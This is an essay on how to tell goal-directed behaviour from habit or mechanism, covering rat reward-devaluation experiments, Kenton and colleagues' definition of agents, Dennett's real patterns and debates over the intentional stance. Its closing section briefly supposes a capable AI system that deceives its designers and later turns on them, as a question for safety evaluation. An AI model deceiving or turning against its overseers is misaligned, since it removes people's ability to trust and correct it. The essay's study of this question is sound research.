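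For Bennett, whether behaviour is evidence of a goal depends on the kind of regularity we find. An animal that makes the same movement whenever it meets the same smell gives us no evidence of a goal, however often we see it happen. We do have evidence if the animal responds to any sign of a leopard with some way of escaping it, and the signs have nothing simpler in common than indicating a leopard. Anecdotes can support this second kind of regularity if they involve different signs and perhaps different escapes. In that case Dennett's advice works, though his account of why it works is misleading.

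Bennett seems right that the situations needn't be novel, since every row of the leopard table could be a regular event. But he underrates experimental control. An observer may wait years for a leopard to sit in the only tree, and can't be sure that there was no faint smell when the animal ran from the sight of a leopard. An experimenter can arrange these conditions, and can also treat a second group of animals identically except for the change being tested.

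### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists who study rats have used such comparison groups for decades to separate goals from habits. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe what happened next:

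1. Some of the rats ate pellets and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, they ate fewer pellets.
2. The other rats also had pellets and illness, but not together.
3. Both groups could then press the lever again, but no pellets came.

The rats whose pellets had been paired with illness pressed the lever less. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant, because pressing produced nothing. They must have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. A rule such as "in this box, press the lever" predicts no difference between the groups.

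*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) surveys this research and gives two criteria for a goal-directed action. The action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the animal must want that outcome at the time. Spoiling the pellets tests the second criterion. To test the first, experimenters make the food equally available whether or not the rat presses. A rat that presses to get food should then press less.

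We can also make an outcome more valuable. In an experiment Dolan and Dayan describe, thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either water or a sodium solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had earned sodium pressed more than the others, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. This answers the worry that rats might have pressed less after the pellets were spoiled because the lever had come to make them queasy or listless.

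Habits do form, but the amount of practice doesn't reliably indicate them. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports experiments in which rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone played. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the pellets had been spoiled. But when rats can press freely for a whole session, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to make them keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat.

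The difference seems to depend on how predictable the reward is. Bouton and his colleagues compared rats that earned a pellet during every tone with rats that earned one during only half the tones, keeping the total number of rewarded presses equal. The first group formed a habit, while the second stayed sensitive to the pellets' value. Bouton suggests that rats pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward is certain. Both groups pressed a lever for food during training, so someone who only watched the training couldn't tell which group had formed a habit.

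### When the test misleads

A rat can keep pressing a lever for a spoiled reward without having a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were sensitive to a spoiled reward after 16 training sessions and insensitive after 31, which is the usual pattern, but they were also insensitive after two and eight sessions. When given a second, unfamiliar lever, the rats with 31 sessions reliably told the two apart, while the barely trained rats treated them much alike. The barely trained rats had apparently not yet settled on one lever or formed a habit of pressing it.

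The animal may also not know that the outcome has lost its value. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats were ill straight after a session with sugar, and half six hours later. In a test the next day, the first group performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after their illness did cut back on the first action. Apparently the first action was not a habit, and the rats had needed to find out how bad the sugar now tasted.

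Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop in the second action to a different process, in which cues close to the reward affect behaviour directly. So a rat may pass the test without considering what its action would bring.

Experimenters therefore need to check that they changed the outcome's value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that incomplete devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), the experimenters took the precaution of comparing each mouse with itself. They let it fill up for 45 minutes on the flavour it had earned by pressing, and on another day on a different flavour. They also found no difference in how much the mice consumed between the two conditions.

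It can be difficult to produce a habit in people at all. Dolan and Dayan describe a study in which extensive training made people insensitive to a spoiled reward, as it does with rats, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failures to induce habits experimentally.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of experiment into a general definition. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

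They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

Going right is therefore best, but so far "always go right" explains the mouse equally well. We can separate the explanations by changing p and q:

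| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

The last row is especially useful because a rule like "choose the side where the cheese usually is" still works when q changes, but fails when the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

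The mouse needs to know about these changes. Kenton and colleagues imagine making each change for many trials in a row and recording the mouse's choices once it has stopped learning. Moving the cheese secretly for a single trial would not show whether the mouse wants the cheese, because a mouse that did would still go right.

Two further experiments show what the adaptation is for. We can make the cheese's arrival independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. We can also arrange for the mouse's choice to have no effect on what happens next. If its behaviour still changes whenever we move the cheese, the change can't be for the sake of the consequences.

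This test excludes objects that produce the right result by accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They criticize Orseau and colleagues' method because it is based only on what a system actually does, and so might count the rock as an agent.

A thermostat also fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy usually doesn't adapt after training, but retraining in a changed world would produce a different policy.

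Bennett would draw this line elsewhere. He imagines "frozen" animals that have evolved a huge variety of ways to get food but can't learn anything new. A small change in the world would put them in trouble, and several changes would kill them. Bennett doubts that such animals exist, but he would let us explain their behaviour by a goal, because knowing why they evolved these responses helps us predict responses we haven't seen. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent would be the animal together with its evolution.

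The definition is also looser in one respect than the test used in the rat experiments. A mouse might simply repeat whichever movement food has followed most often lately. If we move the cheese and give the mouse enough trials, it switches sides, so it counts as an agent. But if we spoiled the cheese and tested the mouse without any, it would carry on as before, and psychologists would call its behaviour a habit. To distinguish this mouse from one that considers what its choice will bring, we have to look at how each responds before the new consequences have retrained it.

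Kenton and colleagues prove that their experiments correctly identify a system's decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change, so a mouse that wants the cheese but plans badly could be misclassified. The experimenter must also be able to make every change the procedure requires. And they assume that only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences, so the proof can't refute someone who thinks a mere mechanism could adapt this way too.

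### Tests for stored goals

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes tests that intervene on the system itself to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about one. It applies the idea to systems ranging from simple dynamical ones to organisms and language models.

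A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl, but it has no part that we could adjust to send it somewhere else. A thermostat stores its setting in its dial, and if we turn the dial from 68 degrees to 60, it keeps the room at the new temperature. This difference is real, but it isn't enough to meet the comparative criterion, because the rule "the switch closes two degrees below the setting" predicts the effect of turning the dial without mentioning a goal.

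Arghal and colleagues instead alter their language model's grid in ways that keep the task equally difficult, and check whether the model performs as well as before. A mirror image of a grid, for example, requires the same number of moves and has the same number of dead ends. We have reason to expect a change in performance if the model has a habit of favouring moves to the right, but not if it has the goal of reaching a certain square. Keeping the difficulty constant matters because a system that fails a harder version may have the goal but lack the ability.

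### Rules added afterwards

Suppose the leopard-avoiding animal passes every test in the table. Someone who prefers mechanisms can still add "climb when you see spots" and "run if the spots are in the tree" until the rule fits every result, and no experiment can prevent this. Someone who prefers goals can do the same, since every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some utility function. If a rat keeps pressing for spoiled pellets, we can always say that it enjoys pressing.

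We therefore have to fix both explanations' predictions before the test, and charge for anything we add later. Some invented numbers show how this affects the choice of experiments. Suppose the goal explanation, including its planner, is 150 bits longer than the smell rule. In each new situation, the animal escapes in a way to which the goal gave a probability of 0.9 and the smell rule 0.05. Each trial then costs the smell rule log₂(0.9/0.05), or about 4.2 bits, more than it costs the goal. Alternatively, its defender can spend 40 bits on an extra rule that predicts one new situation as well as the goal does. We have time for 60 trials:

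| Experiment | Cheapest defence of the smell rule | Cost of defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new situation, 60 times | Add one rule | 40 bits | Smell rule wins by 110 bits |
| Six new situations, 10 times each | Add six rules | 240 bits | Goal wins by 90 bits |
| Sixty new situations, once each | Accept the errors | 250 bits | Goal wins by 100 bits |

However many times we repeat one surprising result, the smell rule needs at most one extra rule to explain it. New situations keep requiring more extra rules, as long as they are different enough that no single one covers several of them. If a single extra rule does cover several, perhaps because all sixty situations involved the same faint sound, we have found a better mechanism and should test the goal against that.

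Even when a goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism does, several different goals may still fit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the question of how to distinguish a goal from a more specific one, and finds this problem in tests of both behaviour and internal activity. Our animal might want to avoid only leopards, or all big cats. Showing it a lion would distinguish between these two goals, but wouldn't reveal whether it also wants to avoid big cats that have just eaten.

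### A checklist for designing a test

1. State the goal and its strongest mechanistic rival precisely enough that each gives probabilities to behaviour in situations nobody has observed yet.

2. Look for situations in which those probabilities differ. Discard any that resemble the scented cloth. A situation in which the rival predicts the wrong behaviour is better than one about which it says nothing, because its defender can fill a gap without admitting a mistake.

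3. Make sure that the system can detect the change and is able to respond in the way the goal predicts.

4. Decide how much it may learn during the test. If the new consequences can retrain it, a habit may pass. To prevent this, withhold the outcome, as the rat experimenters do.

5. Include a comparison that has everything except the crucial change, such as pellets and illness on separate occasions.

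6. Check independently that the change worked, for example by offering the rats the spoiled pellets.

7. Write down the predictions and the scoring method in advance, including the results that would count against the goal.

8. Spread the trials over many different situations, with only enough repetition to rule out flukes.

9. If you repair either explanation afterwards, add the length of the repair to its cost and test the new version in situations that played no part in writing it.

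## Whether the result describes the system or the observer

Every test compares only the explanations that somebody has thought of, and the best of these may differ from person to person. Shah raised this problem in his reply to Fernandez, noting that many people without technical training, including many of his relatives, have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal. If that were enough to make a system dangerous, they should worry that their laptops will take over the world.

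Fernandez saw part of the difficulty, and said that a system *is* goal-directed if you judge the best model by program length, but only *seems* goal-directed to you if you judge it by your own effort. Effort depends on your abilities and interests, which Fernandez thought were fairly similar from person to person. But a laptop's owner and the engineer who designed it have very different best models of the laptop.

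### Ignorance and accuracy

Shah had already noted in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that things often seem less intelligent once we understand them. For example, someone who can instantly name the weekday of any date seems brilliant until they explain the trick. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods, and the complexity of living things by a designer. Natural selection replaced the designer as the explanation and gave better predictions, such as how quickly species can change.

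A goal may be our best model of a system only because we know too little about the system to have a better one, even though the goal predicts it badly. Calling the goal our best model is a claim about the system only when we mean that it predicts the system's behaviour in new situations very accurately.

An invented example shows how to tell whether a result describes the system or the observer. A laptop's screen goes dark when nobody is typing, and its owner concludes that the laptop wants to save its battery. This explanation correctly predicts whether the screen will be on or off 70% of the time, which is better than a coin toss. But the screen also goes dark while the laptop is plugged in and the owner is watching a film. An engineer explains that a timer turns the screen off two minutes after the last key press, and this rule is right 99% of the time. Even before the engineer arrived,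 the owner could have noticed that their best model was often wrong. High accuracy wouldn't have settled whether the result described the laptop or its owner either, since a thermostat's supposed goal predicts its behaviour well.

One reader answered Shah that a good definition should count a mouse as an agent without implying that mice are dangerous. The reader suggested that danger increases with the power of the optimizer in our best model, and the laptop's owner presumably doesn't consider the laptop a powerful optimizer. This addresses the worry about laptops taking over the world, but not the worry about ignorance, because an ignorant owner could also overestimate the laptop's power.

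Another reader concluded that goals exist only in our map of the world, because a bottle cap does what its maker intended, and a person may act without a purpose and invent one afterwards. A third replied that an accurate map of a world with agents in it would have to include their goals, because people keep seeking food and sleep when their circumstances change.

### A timer that nobody has found yet

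Bennett would treat the laptop as he treated the chameleon. If a single mechanism controls the screen, the laptop never wanted to turn it off to save the battery, even when the owner had good reason to think it did. Bennett complains that some philosophers make it sound as if we can simply choose whether to talk this way about people, thermostats and lecterns, and he hopes nobody believes it.

Other discoveries would weaken the goal-based explanation less. Suppose the laptop also slows its processor when idle and puts its disk to sleep, and its designers included all three mechanisms to save the battery. Then no single mechanism explains everything the goal explains. Bennett would probably put the laptop near the bottom of his scale rather than off it.

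This account still depends partly on the observer. Bennett says we have reason to explain behaviour by goals if the resulting groups match our interests and let us make predictions we couldn't make otherwise. So the pattern exists whether or not we care about it, but our reason for using it depends partly on our interests. Bennett also doesn't specify how many parameters two rules can differ in and still count as one mechanism, so someone has to decide.

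### Patterns and compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, draws the line between the world and the observer differently. He prints six frames of 900 dots, all made by a program that draws five black bars and then adds random noise. Giving the colour of every dot is always enough to transmit a frame, and takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern in the data as real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

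Suppose describing the bars takes 50 bits. If 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, we need about 73 more bits to specify which ones, for a total of 123. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the total is about 780 bits, still less than 900. If half are wrong, listing the exceptions takes 900 bits alone, so describing the bars no longer saves any bits, even though the same program printed them.

Dennett rejects the shortcut of naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter, because the names must belong to a system that can describe any frame. A system that names every possible frame needs names of up to 900 bits, though its inventor could still reserve a few very short names for favourite frames.

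If we rewrote the dots in Dennett's example as a string of digits, we might no longer notice the bars, but the data would be just as compressible. In this sense the pattern doesn't depend on the observer. Creatures with other senses might still notice patterns that we miss, and may have different data to compress. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* develops this part of Dennett's idea, treating our everyday picture of the world as a representation of structure in sensory data.

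To show what this means for goals, Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and a single rule determines its next state. If exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. Some groups of cells move across the grid like objects, and in theory we could use them to build a computer that plays chess.

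Here we know the complete rule from the start, and it is simple. Suppose the chess computer occupies three trillion cells and takes 300,000 steps to choose a move. Predicting the move from the rule would take about 10¹⁸ updates, or nearly thirty years at a billion updates per second. Someone who realizes that the grid is playing chess can look for a good move in a few minutes. Describing this particular machine also requires the starting state of its cells, so discovering a simple law doesn't necessarily give us a simple mechanism.

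The laptop's timer, by contrast, is both short and quick to use. On Dennett's account, discovering it doesn't make the owner's pattern unreal, since the goal still predicts the screen better than chance. The owner now has a better pattern and no reason to keep using the old one. Dennett's test is weaker than the comparative criterion, because a real pattern only has to describe the data more efficiently than a complete list does, and many patterns that have nothing to do with goals can do that.

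Dennett reasons about people in the same way. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better than beliefs and desires that we would abandon them. Dennett admits that this might happen, but he says that predicting more in principle isn't enough if the predictions take almost as much work as tracking every detail of the brain.

Dennett also rejects the view, which he attributes to Richard Rorty, that the pattern exists only in the minds of observers. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but they get rich only by selling them, not by betting on them. Beliefs also help predict the effects of interventions. A "Free Lunch" sign should draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people would understand it, and changing its meaning should affect the crowd more than changing its colour.

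### Two patterns in one person

Although Dennett thinks patterns are real, he leaves the choice between them to the observer. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and puts up with a lot of noise. Brown uses a complicated one that predicts some of this noise but takes longer to calculate. In the invented figures below, a correct prediction earns 1 unit:

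| | Correct | Bets per hour | Hourly gain if a mistake costs 1 | Hourly gain if a mistake costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 70% | 360 | 144 | −288 |
| Brown | 95% | 60 | 54 | 42 |

Brown's pattern is more accurate, but Jones earns more when mistakes are cheap.

Brown could still insist on having found more of the truth, so Dennett adds a case in which neither pattern is better overall. Jones and Brown interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations are equally compact and reliable, but they sometimes disagree about what she will do, even in matters of life and death. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and neither finds anything in the results that would help improve their interpretation. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which one describes Ella's real beliefs. Someone who examined her brain closely might have predicted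 a particular decision, but only by giving up the intentional stance for a more detailed one.

Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett considers this a poor analogy because Jones and Brown make different predictions, whereas switching scales never changes the prediction about whether a pond will freeze. Under the comparative criterion, we can treat Ella like the wasp that might love or hate sugar. She has goals if both interpretations beat every mechanism we could use, even if nothing settles exactly what the goals are.

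### Probabilities and optional stances

Orseau and colleagues accept that their result is relative. They subtitled their paper *A Relative Definition of Agency*, and they calculate a subjective probability that depends on the observer's priors. If we had used their method and concluded that the laptop was probably an agent, we would add the timer to the class of devices after the engineer's discovery, or give it more weight, and calculate again. The first answer would still be correct for the devices we had considered, since we would have changed the explanations and not the record of the laptop's behaviour. Two observers who use the same record, classes and weights must get the same number, so the answer isn't arbitrary.

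McGregor and colleagues go further and treat the whole intentional stance as optional. They study what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent would need something more. They want their theory to cover thermostats even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack some important property. They also see it as a strength that an observer can attribute many different combinations of goals and beliefs to the same system.

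Once the observer has chosen an attribution, though, they can't change it however they like. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step but can't tell whether it did. Action A would bring a second success if the first step succeeded, but only action B would bring a first success if it failed. Success counts only once in this framework, so the system should choose B. We can say it acts as if it believed it had failed, although an outside observer would think it had probably succeeded. In general, McGregor and colleagues show that if an attribution fits a system now, an updated version will fit it later, provided we update on the system's inputs and outputs and on its not having succeeded yet.

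Finding the timer doesn't affect this kind of attribution, because the laptop's policy is unchanged and therefore still optimal for the same tasks. This fits with McGregor and colleagues' doubt that we can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour. But an attribution doesn't tell us much if no discovery about the mechanism can overturn it. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the limits on a system's memory and reasoning will help explain why some attributions are more useful than others.

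### Choosing a frame

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes only how well a system fits the model we chose for it. One reason is that goals are vague. For example, it isn't clear whether a mouse wants cheese if it wants cheese with olives but not cheese on its own.

Another reason is that other agents complicate the model. Suppose two mice are looking for the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walked away may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To infer its goal from this move, we have to assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, and decide how far each one reasons about the other's reasoning. Without such simplifications, the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

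These examples show that a score depends on our choice of model, but that doesn't make it a matter of taste. Similarly, a train's speed depends on our choice of reference frame. The train is at rest relative to its passengers and moving relative to the platform, and both are facts. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* applies this idea to agency. To decide whether a system is an agent, we have to choose its boundary, the variables we use to judge whether it causes its own actions, a principle for recognizing when it is pursuing a goal, and the changes in behaviour that count as adapting.

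*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to a perspective and could no longer be an objective feature of a system. This is true of the claim alone that a system has a goal, but anyone can check whether a particular goal predicts the system better than a particular class of mechanisms under a stated scoring method. The comparison with speed fails in one respect, because a speed can be converted from one frame to another, but no rule converts a goal's score against one rival into its score against a different one.

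The essay *Grokking the intentional stance* claims that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. In the comments, Gordon Seidoh Worley replied that no such fact settles whether anything is anything. A reader called dxu objected that limits on our knowledge don't imply a lack of facts, since the sky has a colour even if we can never be certain what it is. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the laptop's nature depends on what its owner knows, but it doesn't answer Dennett's point about Ella, because we could know all the facts about her case and still have two interpretations to choose from.

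In Rajcic and Søgaard's view, discovering the laptop's timer would provide another way to model the laptop but would not show that the first measurement was wrong. They would probably welcome the discovery, because they think biologists' talk of intentions often obscured the underlying mechanisms.

### Looking for the goal inside

We could try to avoid choosing a perspective by looking inside the system. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares goals with honesty. A person is honest in a behavioural sense if they tend to tell the truth, and in a mechanistic sense if they value telling the truth. Similarly, a system has a goal in the mechanistic sense if we can divide its insides into a fairly compact representation of the goal and a process that searches for ways to achieve it. We still compare explanations, but now they have to predict the system's internal structure.

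Shah's example of two programs that play tic-tac-toe shows why the structure matters. One searches through the moves for the best one, and the other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until we change the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second can lose to almost anyone. In reply to a comment, Shah agreed that the table also involves a goal, because someone wanted that behaviour, but he pointed out that the goal need not be inside the program.

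On this view, whether a simple mechanism refutes or confirms a goal depends on what the mechanism does. Finding the timer would refute the claim that the laptop has a goal, but finding a stored goal with a search process attached would confirm it. A comment on the essay raises the same difficulty that the chess program's source code did. A simple model of the search may predict the system better than the intentional stance does, and we might then deny that the system has a goal because we have found the goal inside it. To avoid this, we have to ask whether the mechanism represents and pursues a goal before we treat it as a rival explanation.

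Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can find goals this way. Different systems may implement the same goal differently, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse can learn to search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. They also cite research in which mice's brain activity tracked their progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

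In an experiment meant to support this argument, researchers trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which is a good reason not to rely on this method alone. But the weights may still contain the information. If the two tasks require different dividing lines, we could use the weights to run each network on examples from both tasks and see which one it performs better.

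### Whether the criterion comes too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, saw an advantage in Fernandez's version of the criterion, since we want efficient models of systems anyway. But he doubted that it helps with the most important questions. Suppose someone proposes a design for a very capable AI system, and we want to know whether the system might deceive us and later turn on us. Under Fernandez's criterion, we would ask whether an expected utility maximizer is the most efficient model of the system. We could calculate what the system would do and compare this with what various maximizers would do, but then we could probably answer the original question directly. Or we could examine the design and notice that it resembles a procedure for maximizing utility, but then, Kokotajlo suggests, we might as well predict the system's behaviour directly from the design.

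The first half of this objection is too strong if we can observe some of the system's behaviour, because we can then apply the criterion without knowing the behaviour we want to predict. Suppose the goal of winning predicts a chess program's behaviour over 100 games better than the best rival explanation does. We can then use that goal to predict the next 10,000 games without first calculating the program's moves.

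This reply holds only if the new situations are enough like the old ones. In the comments on *Grokking the intentional stance*, Shah asked why a goal that has predicted a system reliably so far should keep doing so in situations where the prediction is human extinction. He and jbkjr, who wrote the essay, agreed that building such a model requires further assumptions about how the system works inside. So Kokotajlo is right about designs that nobody has run and behaviour too dangerous to observe even once, because a comparison based on past behaviour can't give us the answer in those cases.

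We then have to examine the design, as he says, but this doesn't make the goal redundant. Suppose we read the code of the tic-tac-toe program and find that it searches for a winning move under whatever rules we give it. Knowing this goal lets us predict, without running the search ourselves, that the program will avoid three in a row under the reversed rules.
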